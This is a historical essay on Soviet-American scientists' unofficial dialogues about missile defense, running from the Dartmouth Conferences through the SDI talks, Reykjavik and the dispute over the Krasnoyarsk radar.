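The discussion at Kiev was less disciplined than it later became. Mark Hatfield, the other senator, described the formal sessions in an account for an Oregon newspaper, which Church attached to his report. He wrote that the Soviets were often more interested in presenting the party line than in exchanging opinions, and that they began with routine denunciations of American imperialism. General James Gavin, who led the American delegation and had opposed the Vietnam War, finally told them that the Soviet Union had armed America's enemies in Vietnam and Korea.

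Hatfield expected the session on the environment to be easier. But Evgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet weather service, opened it by saying that pollution would end when every nation became socialist. Hatfield replied by complaining about Soviet fishing boats off Oregon. They eventually agreed that an American environmental scientist would return the next month to work with Soviet experts. Hatfield found the Soviets more flexible at meals. The Pravda commentator brought him a birthday cake, and after dinner the Soviets joined in singing "He's Got the Whole World in His Hands."

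Disarmament was not one of the three topics on the agenda, but the participants wrote in their joint communiqué that they had given it much attention. They agreed that the arms race had to end, and hoped that the American-Soviet agreement of May 20 to work out limits on missile defense would soon lead to important decisions. They did not suggest what those limits should be.

### An afternoon with Kosygin

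Kosygin received Church, Gavin, Rockefeller and Charles Yost, a former ambassador to the United Nations, on July 16. He had not received American visitors for six months. Church wrote his account from his own notes and Yost's more detailed ones, and warned that some of Kosygin's meaning might have been lost in translation.

Church brought up the arms talks. He said the two countries could agree to limit weapons without fully trusting each other, because both now had surveillance satellites. Kosygin answered that arms control was the focal point of relations between the two countries, and that both had more than enough strategic weapons. He said any agreement therefore had to preserve the status quo, so neither side could take another leap forward.

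He did not explain what kind of leap he meant. The United States had recently begun to deploy MIRVs, and Safeguard might have grown into a defense of the whole country, so he could have meant either or both. In Church's account he never mentioned missile defense or repeated his old complaint that McNamara had treated the defense of cities as a question of cost. He may have changed his mind about that complaint since 1967, or seen no reason to raise it with a banker and a senator. His principle was equally consistent with thinking all missile defenses dangerous and with wanting only to stop the American system.

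Kosygin was also less confident than Church about verification. He said that the two sides would need some trust, because a country could hide weapons in "closed laboratories" while pretending to have abolished them. Americans more often expressed this fear about the Soviet Union. The problem applied mainly to the total abolition of nuclear weapons, which Kosygin said his government favored. Twenty hidden missiles make little difference if each side has 1,000, but they give one side a nuclear monopoly if both are supposed to have none. Satellites could not see inside a laboratory, but they could count missile silos and find large radars, which was enough to check an agreement like the ABM Treaty.

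Church thought complete disarmament was impossible while the two countries distrusted each other so much, and said they would have to go one step at a time. He blamed the distrust on the size of the two arsenals, but Kosygin blamed the press, radio and television, and said he had seen no mistrust in the faces of the American people at Glassboro. Kosygin also complained about American politicians who attacked the Soviet Union to win elections and forgot that foreigners were listening. Church answered that candidates were free to say what they pleased.

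He was much more specific about trade. He described a copper deposit in the Soviet Far East and suggested that an American company could supply the mining equipment and be paid in copper. He told Rockefeller which Soviet committee to approach. With a slight smile, he added that he understood the United States considered copper too strategic to trade with the Soviet Union. He had reason to be more specific about trade, because Rockefeller's bank might have helped arrange a copper deal, while none of the visitors could offer him anything on interceptors, and he had official negotiators for that.

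Dartmouth seems to have had little influence on the ABM Treaty. The participants at Kiev only welcomed a decision that the two governments had already made. Church could tell his committee that Kosygin claimed to take the talks seriously, which may have been reassuring, but the Senate approved the treaty the following year by 88 votes to 2, so it probably did not need his help. Philip Stewart, who directed the conference for many years, does not treat the treaty as a major part of its history either. His *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* (2020) covers the first thirty years in one chapter and gives whole chapters to the civil war in Tajikistan, the crisis in Ukraine and Russian interference in American elections.

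### The Arms Control Task Force

Dartmouth took up missile defense more systematically in the 1980s. At a full conference in 1981, the participants asked what had happened to détente, the period of better relations that had produced the treaty. According to Saunders, some of their answers concerned new weapons and the failures of arms control, and others concerned conflicts in places such as Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. The participants set up a task force on each subject.

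The Arms Control Task Force first met in April 1983, the month after Reagan announced SDI. It had met fifteen times by 1992, and missile defense was among its subjects. Its leaders were Doty and Arbatov, who had been in opposing delegations in Moscow in 1967. The task force gave Doty a regular bilateral forum again, eight years after the last SADS meeting. Unlike Millionshchikov, Doty's earlier partner, Arbatov was a specialist on the United States, better qualified to judge whether Congress would pay for a space-based defense than whether it would work. Soviet physicists discussed the technical question with Americans through other channels.

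The American regulars at Dartmouth included Brent Scowcroft, who had been President Ford's national security adviser. In March 1984, Scowcroft and General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to Moscow for confidential talks about the deadlocked arms negotiations. Reagan administration officials said that the Soviets had seemed eager for the visit, but that top Soviet officials rebuffed the two men when they arrived.

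Two months later, 18 Americans and 12 Soviets met at Dartmouth College for the fourteenth full conference, with Cousins and Arbatov as co-chairmen. Arms control was on the agenda, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984), but the sessions were closed and the participants issued no public statement. Their spokesman told reporters that they would concentrate on regional conflicts and economic relations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Helps Lead US-Soviet Talks*. Sherry remembered that the organizers gave up communiqués "after the first few meetings," but the participants at Kiev, the sixth conference, had published one, so the change must have come later than that. Without communiqués, the delegations no longer had to spend time negotiating wording that both governments could accept in public.

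### Meeting the same people again

The task forces also brought participants together more often. The full conference met every year and a half or two years, but Saunders's group on regional conflicts met about every six months, with many of the same members. Yevgeny Primakov, its first Soviet co-chairman, told him that each meeting would start where the last had ended, so that they would not repeat old complaints. Gottemoeller (2004), reviewing James Voorhees's history of the conference, *Dialogue Sustained* (2002), thought that Dartmouth had succeeded, though only intermittently, because it brought together a consistent group of experts.

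Saunders gave an example of what such a group could explain. The Soviets asked why the United States would not simply cooperate with them to revive a Middle East peace conference. The Americans answered that no secretary of state could promise unconditional cooperation with "godless Communists" on the future of the Jewish state, because American voters would not accept it. A diplomat would have found that hard to say in a negotiation. Ruina had wanted this kind of frankness about weapons in 1967, but after three days he had no second chance to ask. A group that met twice a year could return to questions its members had avoided earlier.

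It is harder to show that any of this changed what governments did. Saunders's best example was Afghanistan, which his task force put on its agenda in November 1986. He remembered a Saturday in Moscow when Yuli Vorontsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, questioned the Americans for about two hours, mostly about the Afghan resistance and what might happen if Soviet troops left. The next day George Shultz, the American secretary of state, arrived to discuss the same subject. But Saunders did not know what Vorontsov had told Shultz, and could not remember which year it was. Gorbachev had already decided to withdraw by then, having told the Politburo in November 1986 that he wanted the war over within two years, though Vorontsov may have learned something useful about how to do it.

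After 1985, Gorbachev's advisers promoted ideas about shared security known as the "new political thinking." Saunders said that virtually everyone who wrote the articles and speeches on these ideas had taken part in Dartmouth or a similar dialogue. When asked what Dartmouth's most important product was, Arbatov said it was the people whose minds had changed.

The Kiev list supports part of this. Arbatov, Primakov, Vitaly Zhurkin and Vladimir Petrovsky, all of whom Saunders named, were there in 1971, fourteen years before Gorbachev came to power. But the Soviet Union sent its foreign affairs specialists to these meetings, and those specialists would have written most of the articles anyway. If 90 of 100 such specialists had attended some dialogue with Americans, and ten of the 100 later became reformers for reasons unrelated to the meetings, about nine of those ten would still have been participants.

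Some of the younger Soviets may have had doubts before they met many Americans. At Kiev, Hatfield thought that the older leaders completely believed in the party's ideology, but that the middle-aged and younger participants were sometimes subtly detached from it, as if the rhetoric were a facade. Primakov was then 41 and Petrovsky 38. If Hatfield was right, the meetings may have given such people arguments and a vocabulary for views they already half held. Saunders thought they had picked up the word "interdependent" this way. This would be a smaller effect than changing their minds, but it could still have mattered when Gorbachev went looking for new ideas.

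Most of the people who have written or spoken about Dartmouth's influence had some stake in it. Voorhees and Saunders both worked with the Kettering Foundation, which funded the conference for many years, and the foundation published Stewart's books. Stewart attended 120 of the 148 sessions. Such people know the conference better than anyone else, but their memories do not always agree. Sherry recalled that Primakov still came to meetings when he sat on Gorbachev's Presidential Council, which did not exist until 1990. Saunders said that Primakov's last meeting was in May or June of 1988.

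Long acquaintance could also make the participants less useful as messengers. David Mathews, the president of the Kettering Foundation, writes in a preface to Stewart's *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021) that Dartmouth has "a blended voice all its own," neither American nor Russian. He means this as praise, and a blended voice helps a group trying to solve a shared problem. It is less helpful to a government that wants to know what the other side fears about a weapon, because the government needs to hear those fears before the two delegations have softened them.

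The full conferences stopped in 1990 and did not resume until 2014. Yuri Shafranik, a later Russian co-chairman, explains in the same book that the leaders of the two countries were now talking directly, and the unofficial channel seemed to have served its purpose.

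## The talks on the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1987

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked the scientists who had given the United States nuclear weapons to find a way of making those weapons "impotent and obsolete." His request led to the Strategic Defense Initiative and reversed the positions the two sides had taken at Udaipur in 1964. There, Americans had argued that defending cities would speed up the arms race and make a first strike more tempting, and Millionshchikov had answered that a government must protect its people. Now Reagan wanted to protect Americans, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days that the shield would take away the Soviet ability to retaliate and give the United States the means for a first strike.

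Many American scientists still opposed missile defense after their government came to support it. In May 1985 more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to give up such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The Soviet and American scientists who met in the 1980s therefore mostly agreed about missile defense, and the harder task for each group was to persuade its own government.

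### The case for the shield

In his speech Reagan contrasted "stability through offensive threat," the mutual vulnerability behind the ABM Treaty, with "a truly lasting stability" that defenses might one day provide. He also offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. His administration no longer accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent, and it instructed American delegates to a later review of the treaty to reject any language calling it a workable long-term solution. The instructions are printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

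Supporters of SDI also worried about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, its heaviest missiles, which could each carry ten warheads. The administration argued that these threatened American missiles in their silos. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1983 that defenses could increase stability by making an attack on the silos less useful. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed the program, printed his remark in its newsletter *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984).

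Perle's argument does not require a perfect shield. Suppose the Soviet Union fires two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. About 40 missiles survive. If a shield stops half the warheads, each warhead's chance of destroying its target falls to 40%, and about 360 missiles survive. A thousand warheads would still get through, a catastrophe if they were aimed at cities, but the Soviet Union could no longer expect to disarm the United States.

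Gell-Mann had made a similar point about defending missile bases, which he considered stabilizing. A shield in space was a problem because it would cover the cities as well as the silos, and because it would work best against a weakened Soviet retaliation.

American officials had the same fear about Soviet defenses. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes an intelligence estimate that the Soviets probably had little confidence in their defenses against a full American attack but saw considerable value in them against a weakened American retaliation. The Soviet Union still had interceptors around Moscow and was developing better ones. It had deployed an anti-satellite weapon in the early 1970s, and it was building a radar in Siberia that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. American supporters of SDI could reasonably ask why only the United States should hold back.

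Supporters of the shield disagreed about how much it could do. The physicist Edward Teller told a House committee in November 1983 that in the ideal case a defense would save every life. At the same hearings Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's chief engineer, warned members that the cost would stagger them. His charts listed twelve problems, each of which he considered as hard as building the atomic bomb or putting a man on the moon.

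### What Moscow feared

The Soviet deterrent was more vulnerable than the Americans realized. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, while the United States had 24% of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines. American analysts thought that as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles might survive a first strike. The true figure in 1979 was about 300, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, and more accurate American missiles were on the way.

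Ruina had hoped to hear this kind of fact in Moscow in 1967, but a Soviet scientist who revealed it would have been telling the Americans that a first strike would leave fewer than half as many missiles as they thought.

Soviet officials also feared that the United States would use weapons in orbit to attack. They avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons," a term the Soviet military had coined to include devices that could hit targets on the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear. In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March, wrote to Reagan that it made no difference whether missiles or lasers carried out a disarming first strike, except that lasers could do it almost instantly.

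The Soviet fear of an expensive race was more ambiguous. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Academy's Institute of Space Research, told American visitors in 1983 that his country could not afford the $20 billion to $25 billion that Congress might appropriate for missile defense. But he also said that it would have "its own approach," which was to build more missiles and warheads, and that this would be cheaper and more effective. If he was right, the Soviet Union did not have to enter the race it said it feared.

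Some of the anger probably came from a sense of betrayal. The Soviets had accepted the American argument for limiting defenses, or at least had signed a treaty based on it, and the Americans now seemed to be abandoning it. Westwick adds that Soviet leaders had great faith in American ingenuity. They had watched the United States develop one new weapon after another, starting with the atomic bomb, and a Soviet physicist who told them that this one would fail was asking them to disregard that record.

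### Two meanings of stability

In January 1985 the two governments agreed that new arms talks should aim at "strengthening strategic stability." *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the governments meant different things by this phrase and that Washington used its own meaning to seek an advantage.

In the older meaning of stability, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out in 1961, both countries had to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate. That would have meant limiting accurate offensive weapons as well as defenses. The Reagan administration applied the idea selectively. It called the heavy Soviet missiles destabilizing because they were threatening and vulnerable, and described new American bombers, submarine missiles and eventually SDI as stabilizing. It said much less about the growing ability of American weapons to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

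The timing suggests that politics played a part in the emphasis on stability. Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed the talks in November 1981. The word became prominent the next year, when a popular movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons and Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a dramatic proposal to take away its momentum. Later, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

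The strongest evidence concerns mobile missiles. Under the older definition, the United States should have welcomed Soviet mobile missiles because they were likely to survive a first strike. Instead, it proposed banning them on the ground that nobody could verify their numbers. Some officials also complained in private that American forces could not target the missiles effectively, which shows that these officials did not want Soviet retaliation to be secure.

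The talk of stability may still have been sincere. A heavy missile in a fixed silo does give its owner a reason to fire early, and some experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry agreed that their country relied too much on such missiles. The Soviet definition was self-serving too, since it would have protected the SS-18s while stopping SDI and long-range American cruise missiles. But the argument shows that the scientists' talks were limited, because American physicists could explain to their Soviet colleagues what would make the nuclear balance stable without being able to promise that their own government wanted stability.

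### An open letter and its answer

After Reagan's speech, a group of Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov wrote an open letter to their American colleagues. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, summarized it in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). The Soviets recalled the discussions that had led to the 1972 treaty and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds.

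The letter also served the Soviet government's campaign against SDI. Pravda had published an open letter from Soviet scientists, apparently the same one, on April 10. According to Physics Today, only the Federation of American Scientists answered directly. Von Hippel, its chairman, and Jeremy Stone, its director, replied, "We want the ABM Treaty strengthened rather than weakened." The exchange appears in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), in which the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall the contacts they took part in.

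Velikhov invited the Federation to Moscow. The Federation had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly because the Soviet government had exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. It decided to accept the invitation and to raise Sakharov's case in Moscow.

Their host was the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which Velikhov had founded that May. Its members included the director of the Hermitage Museum and several medical researchers, but Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on American military policy, led the work on missile defense. After some debate the committee had decided to produce studies as well as declarations. Stone, who had spent years urging the Soviets to limit missile defense, found this change startling.

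### Six days in Moscow and Tbilisi

Stone, von Hippel, John Holdren and John Pike landed in Moscow on November 20, 1983. Stone's diary of the trip, in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Visit to Moscow Initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983), describes a meeting that was part technical seminar and part performance.

In Moscow, Sagdeev explained why many Soviets thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. The Americans had refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They were making their missiles more accurate, planning to put the new MX missile in vulnerable silos, and deploying Pershing missiles in Europe. Some officials had also talked about winning a nuclear war. The fear he described concerned the whole American program, and a missile shield would be the last addition to it.

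The main talks took place in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. Soviet specialists presented a paper on American space-based defenses, and Alexei Vasiliev made the familiar argument that such systems would make a first strike more appealing. Stone, who had spent about ten years trying to persuade Soviet scientists of this, wrote that they "certainly understand it now."

The two sides disagreed about motives. Vasiliev reasoned that if even a partial shield would cost at least $400 billion, its builders must be planning to use it with a first strike. The Americans accepted the technical argument but did not think this conclusion followed, since a government can spend heavily on a bad idea without planning a war. At breakfast the next day, Pike and Stone discussed whether to emphasize the danger of a first strike. Doing so would encourage a rather unreal way of thinking about war, but ignoring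 the danger would make it harder for them to stop the arms race.

Holdren said that neither country could let the other waste its money on defenses, because military planners assume the worst and would react to a system even if it was unlikely to work.

Soon after the talks began, Stone discovered that someone was recording them for radio, and he had to object twice before the recording stopped. At another point a television crew came in, and Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, began a speech in his father's style. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, von Hippel recalled that Velikhov cut Gromyko off, and the scientists then pulled their chairs into a small circle and began to talk seriously. The kind of group Ruina had wanted in 1967, a few people at a blackboard, was now possible, though keeping the discussions private still took some effort.

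The Soviets were less open about their own weapons. The paper dealt only with American systems, and when the visitors asked why, their hosts said that only the Americans had proposed any. But the Soviet Union had been developing Skif, an orbital laser station for attacking satellites, since 1976. Velikhov had built high-powered lasers and advised the leadership on missile defense, so he very probably knew about such work, although some of his colleagues may not have.

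Von Hippel noticed that the joint discussions concentrated on American programs, because the Soviet scientists learned about American weapons from the American trade press and the Soviet Union had no such press. This made it easier for Moscow to claim that it was only responding to the American programs. When Pike asked what the Soviet moratorium on testing antisatellite weapons covered, Velikhov looked for his copy of the text and eventually said that the question was beyond the Academy, so the Americans left without an answer.

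They did raise Sakharov's exile, and Gromyko walked out. Official relations were getting worse. The talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe collapsed during the visit, and it took the two governments another year to agree to resume arms negotiations. Sagdeev told Peace Magazine that Velikhov became an important alternative channel between the governments. In December Velikhov traveled to Washington for a Senate forum on nuclear war.

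### The price of a countermeasure

The Tbilisi paper came from a working group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin. Its summary, which the Federation of American Scientists printed in English, began with a five-megawatt laser and a four-meter mirror. Engineers might build a prototype within eight to ten years. Eighteen orbiting stations of this kind could destroy only about 15 missiles if the Soviet Union launched many at once, or up to 100 if it spread the launches over fifteen minutes.

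To destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, each station would need a 60-megawatt laser and a 15-meter mirror, and its fuel load would rise from 45 tonnes to more than 700. The intensity of a laser beam at a distance grows with its power and with the square of the mirror's diameter. By that measure each of the new stations would have to be about 170 times as strong as the prototype:

(60 ÷ 5) × (15 ÷ 4)² ≈ 169

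The group estimated that an effective layer would need at least 50 stations and cost about $400 billion. The attacker could counter it for $4 billion to $8 billion, or 1% to 2% of that cost. Velikhov, who now held Millionshchikov's former post at the Academy, chaired the committee that had calculated this exchange ratio. In 1964 Millionshchikov had ridiculed the Americans for bringing such ratios to Udaipur.

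The countermeasures were fairly simple. A rising missile is an attractive target because its engine burns brightly and it has not yet released its warheads. A faster-burning engine gives the defender less time to hit it. Spinning the missile spreads the laser's heat around its body, and a protective coating absorbs some of it. Decoys confuse the later layers of the defense. The attacker can also destroy the stations, which are expensive and few, so the defender needs another defense to protect them.

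The summary also explained why several layers would not solve the problem. If 1,000 missiles carry ten warheads each, and each of three layers stops 90% of what reaches it, ten warheads still arrive:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

Ten warheads would do tremendous damage. But if an American first strike left the Soviet Union with only 300 such missiles, the same calculation gives three warheads. The authors argued that a shield might encourage illusions about surviving a nuclear war, but they gave no figure for what would happen after a first strike, which would have required an estimate of how many Soviet missiles might survive.

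The Americans probably taught them little of this. The group was circulating drafts in Moscow in 1983 and had its paper ready when the visitors arrived. Soviet scientists had also fought over similar schemes before. Velikhov wrote in Physics Today that the defeat of the 1969 particle-beam proposal had "vaccinated" them against such ideas. Another dispute came around 1980, when the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey proposed a new missile defense.

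American physicists could offer a credible opinion of American technology. Von Hippel recalled that Reagan's speech had created uncertainty about whether missile defense might work after all. A Soviet leader who admired American engineering had more reason to believe a skeptical American physicist than a Soviet one. But he might have suspected that the skeptics who came to Moscow were Reagan's opponents and did not know what the secret laboratories had achieved.

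### CISAC and the space-strike question

CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control, had more influence in Washington than the Federation. Doty had helped found it as a successor to SADS, and its members included the physicists Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and Charles Townes, all experienced government advisers. Garwin recalled that it was meant to meet Soviet scientists once or twice a year. Velikhov told Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that one meeting took place in Washington only a week before Reagan's speech. By the time the Federation's delegation reached Moscow, Velikhov's committee was already talking to CISAC. (The arms control task force of the Dartmouth Conferences discussed missile defense as well.)

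CISAC also advised the State Department, which in early 1986 wanted to know whether the Soviet fear of space-strike weapons made sense. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had concluded that lasers strong enough for missile defense could set cities on fire within minutes. Gorbachev had raised the subject at his summit with Reagan in Geneva that November. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced."

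In March, Garwin, Townes and Richard Muller briefed the department. They judged lasers inefficient for starting fires and useless against missile silos, but thought lasers might damage aircraft or submarines in port. The most powerful offensive use would be to blind people over large areas, a possibility that troubled two reviewers of the paper. The three scientists concluded that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, and that the United States could credibly say it did not intend SDI for attack.

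Shultz had suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI, but the physicists saw no reason to do so. When Gorbachev brought up the danger again at Reykjavik in October, Reagan replied much as they had advised, saying that this was not SDI's purpose and that ballistic missiles were better weapons.

The physicists were probably right about the lasers, but Gorbachev had already told Reagan that neither country could rely on assurances of good intentions. The physicists had themselves written that their position raised a question of intent versus capability. In May 1986, two months after the briefing, the Soviets offered a package that included a commitment not to develop offensive weapons under SDI, which was close to Shultz's idea. The package also contained demands that Washington found unacceptable, so an agreement on this point might not have led to a larger one.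 Still, American scientists who met the Soviets regularly had helped their government dismiss one of the Soviets' main fears.

### The advice Moscow did not take

Soviet scientists had better access to their country's leaders than their American colleagues did. According to von Hippel and colleagues, Velikhov went with Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and then became a close adviser to him. Sagdeev led several studies that advised against copying SDI and recommended cheap countermeasures. Velikhov also chaired a secret commission on beam weapons for the Military-Industrial Commission, with members from the armed forces and the arms industry. The beam-weapons commission concluded that even prototype weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

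To test how much such advice mattered, Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. They show that in July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the leadership approved two very large research programs that resembled SDI. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space weapons, including Skif. By 1995, the programs were to provide the technology for a multilayered defense, in case the leadership decided to build one.

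The scientists had therefore lost, at least for the time being. Podvig explains that the arms industry saw SDI as an opportunity to get money for projects it already wanted, and that it did not normally consider whether a weapon would be destabilizing. Even the reports that doubted beam weapons recommended continuing research on them, and an industrial ministry could easily use that recommendation to get funding.

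The scientists may have had more influence on antisatellite weapons. A group of Americans that included Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan had asked both leaders to ban weapons in space, and Andropov wrote back that he shared their concern, according to Time. In August 1983 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing antisatellite weapons. Podvig thinks the scientists' efforts and an older Soviet policy of seeking such a ban both contributed to this. But development continued, and in November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of an antisatellite missile launched from a fighter, the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon.

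### From Geneva to Reykjavik

Gorbachev made SDI the main obstacle to an agreement with Reagan. At Geneva in November 1985 he accepted the American goal of cutting strategic weapons by half, on the understanding that neither country would start an arms race in space. In May 1986 his negotiators stopped insisting on a complete ban on space weapons and proposed that both countries promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years.

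At Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, Gorbachev reduced this to ten years. He also agreed to give up half of the SS-18s and offered to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe. On the last day he and Reagan appeared to agree in principle to abolish all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted to confine research on space-based defenses to the laboratory for the ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

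It is strange that Gorbachev let so much depend on where the Americans tested SDI if the Soviet Union could defeat it for a fiftieth of its cost. In March he had himself asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" His scientists had told him that the shield was dangerous, which was a reason to try to stop it, but also that he could defeat it cheaply, in which case he could ignore it.

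The claims are compatible if a country needs years to prepare its countermeasures, or if it fears an attack that would leave it few missiles to use them on. Another explanation, from Podvig, is that Gorbachev was also trying to control his own arms industry. As long as SDI continued, the ministries could demand a Soviet version, and the political leaders were not confident that they could refuse. An American promise to keep SDI in the laboratory would have helped Gorbachev keep Soviet designers there as well.

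By the autumn of 1986, Soviet industry had almost finished Skif-DM, an 80-ton spacecraft that would test parts of a laser weapon in orbit. Such a test would have been hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's request at Reykjavik that October that Reagan confine tests of space-based missile defenses to the laboratory. In February 1987 officials canceled the experiments that looked like weapons tests, and in May the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The new Energia rocket worked, but a guidance error kept Skif-DM from reaching orbit, which probably saved the Soviet government some embarrassment. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

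### Separating the missiles from SDI

Gorbachev freed Sakharov in December 1986. Two months later, at a large international forum in Moscow, Sakharov criticized SDI but also argued against the Soviet "package," which made cuts in nuclear weapons depend on an agreement to limit SDI. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov considered this speech the most important of the three he gave there. The Soviet press reported his criticism of SDI and left out his main points.

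A few weeks later Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without an agreement on SDI. Westwick doubts that Sakharov changed Gorbachev's mind, although the timing suggests it. Sakharov had just returned from nearly seven years of exile and had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968. He also did not address the fear of space-strike weapons. Gorbachev continued to make cuts in long-range missiles depend on SDI until 1989, so he accepted at most part of Sakharov's advice.

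Podvig gives more weight to what happened inside the Soviet government after Reykjavik. On October 14, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry for ways to counter an American shield. A memorandum from late January 1987, a month before the change of policy, already described faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, rotating missiles and new decoys. Designers also studied a version of the SS-18 with eight separate second stages, so that one missile would become eight targets early in its flight.

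The leadership approved the resulting programs that summer. By Soviet estimates, the program to attack American satellites would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The Soviet Union never deployed most of these countermeasures, which it intended mainly for use if arms control failed. Podvig thinks having a plan gave the leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions.

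The plan closely resembled what Sagdeev's group had recommended in 1983, but that does not show that the scientists were responsible for it. Analysts in both countries had discussed the same countermeasures, and the missile designers had begun some of their projects by 1984. The designers also had a reason of their own to like the idea, since it gave them new missiles to build. Sagdeev's advice was easier to adopt once it meant different work for part of the arms industry rather than just less work.

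Kataev's papers may understate the scientists' role, because they come from the office that supervised the arms industry and may not record what Velikhov said to Gorbachev in private. But if personal access had been enough, the scientists should have been able to prevent the decisions of July 1985. More likely, the scientists gave Gorbachev an argument he could not use until the military and industry had turned it into a program.

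Podvig finds little evidence for the view, later held by supporters of SDI, that the program forced the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Most of the projects in the Soviet response were older than SDI, many existed only on paper, and the efficiency of military spending became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, made a more limited claim. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he always felt that the program had played some role in the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev did want to avoid the cost of a future arms race. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that if they insisted on matching the Americans rifle for rifle, they could "forget about building socialism."

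Gorbachev also had a good reason to separate the intermediate-range missiles from SDI. The American Pershings in Europe could reach Soviet targets with very little warning, and they were part of the first-strike threat that Sagdeev had described in 1983. By making their removal depend on SDI, Gorbachev was leaving that threat in place to bargain over a system that might never work.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Washington in December 1987. When Reagan said that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead if he wanted to. "I think you're wasting money," he said. "I don't think it will work." Holdren had warned in Tbilisi that planners would not be able to stay calm about such spending, even if it was wasted, because they had to assume the worst. By then the Soviet government had approved a plan for how to respond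 if SDI worked.

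## The Krasnoyarsk radar visit and the later life of the ABM Treaty

While Gorbachev was trying to stop SDI, American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing its own nationwide missile defense. They feared breakout, a quick move from permitted activity to a banned capability before the rival can respond. The ABM Treaty allowed each country one site with no more than 100 interceptors. A country could secretly make and store more interceptors, but it could not hide the large radars needed to guide them, which took years to build. If the radars were already in place, completing the defense might take only months.

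In 1983 American intelligence discovered a very large radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The two governments argued about it for six years, and in 1987 Soviet scientists took a group of Americans to see it.

### A radar facing the wrong way

In Article VI of the ABM Treaty, each country promised not to deploy new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward." The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 740 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia.

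The negotiators wanted to separate early warning from battle management, which is the use of radar data to direct interceptors at incoming warheads. Similar radars can do both jobs. A radar on the coast can detect approaching missiles, but it can't track the warheads once they have passed. A radar in the interior can keep tracking them toward their targets, which provides the data interceptors need.

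The treaty exempted radars for tracking satellites, and the Soviets said that Krasnoyarsk was one of these. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) told Congress that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet coverage. President Reagan feared a nationwide defense because of this radar and because the Soviets were also building three more large radars in permitted places, testing parts of an ABM system that they could set up in months, and developing antiaircraft missiles that might stop some warheads. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports Richard Perle's argument that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense.

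CIA officials were more cautious. Lawrence Gershwin told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would direct interceptors, but did not necessarily show that the Soviets intended to build a nationwide system. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, pointed out that a few large, fixed radars would be easy targets, so a defense that depended on them might not be worth having.

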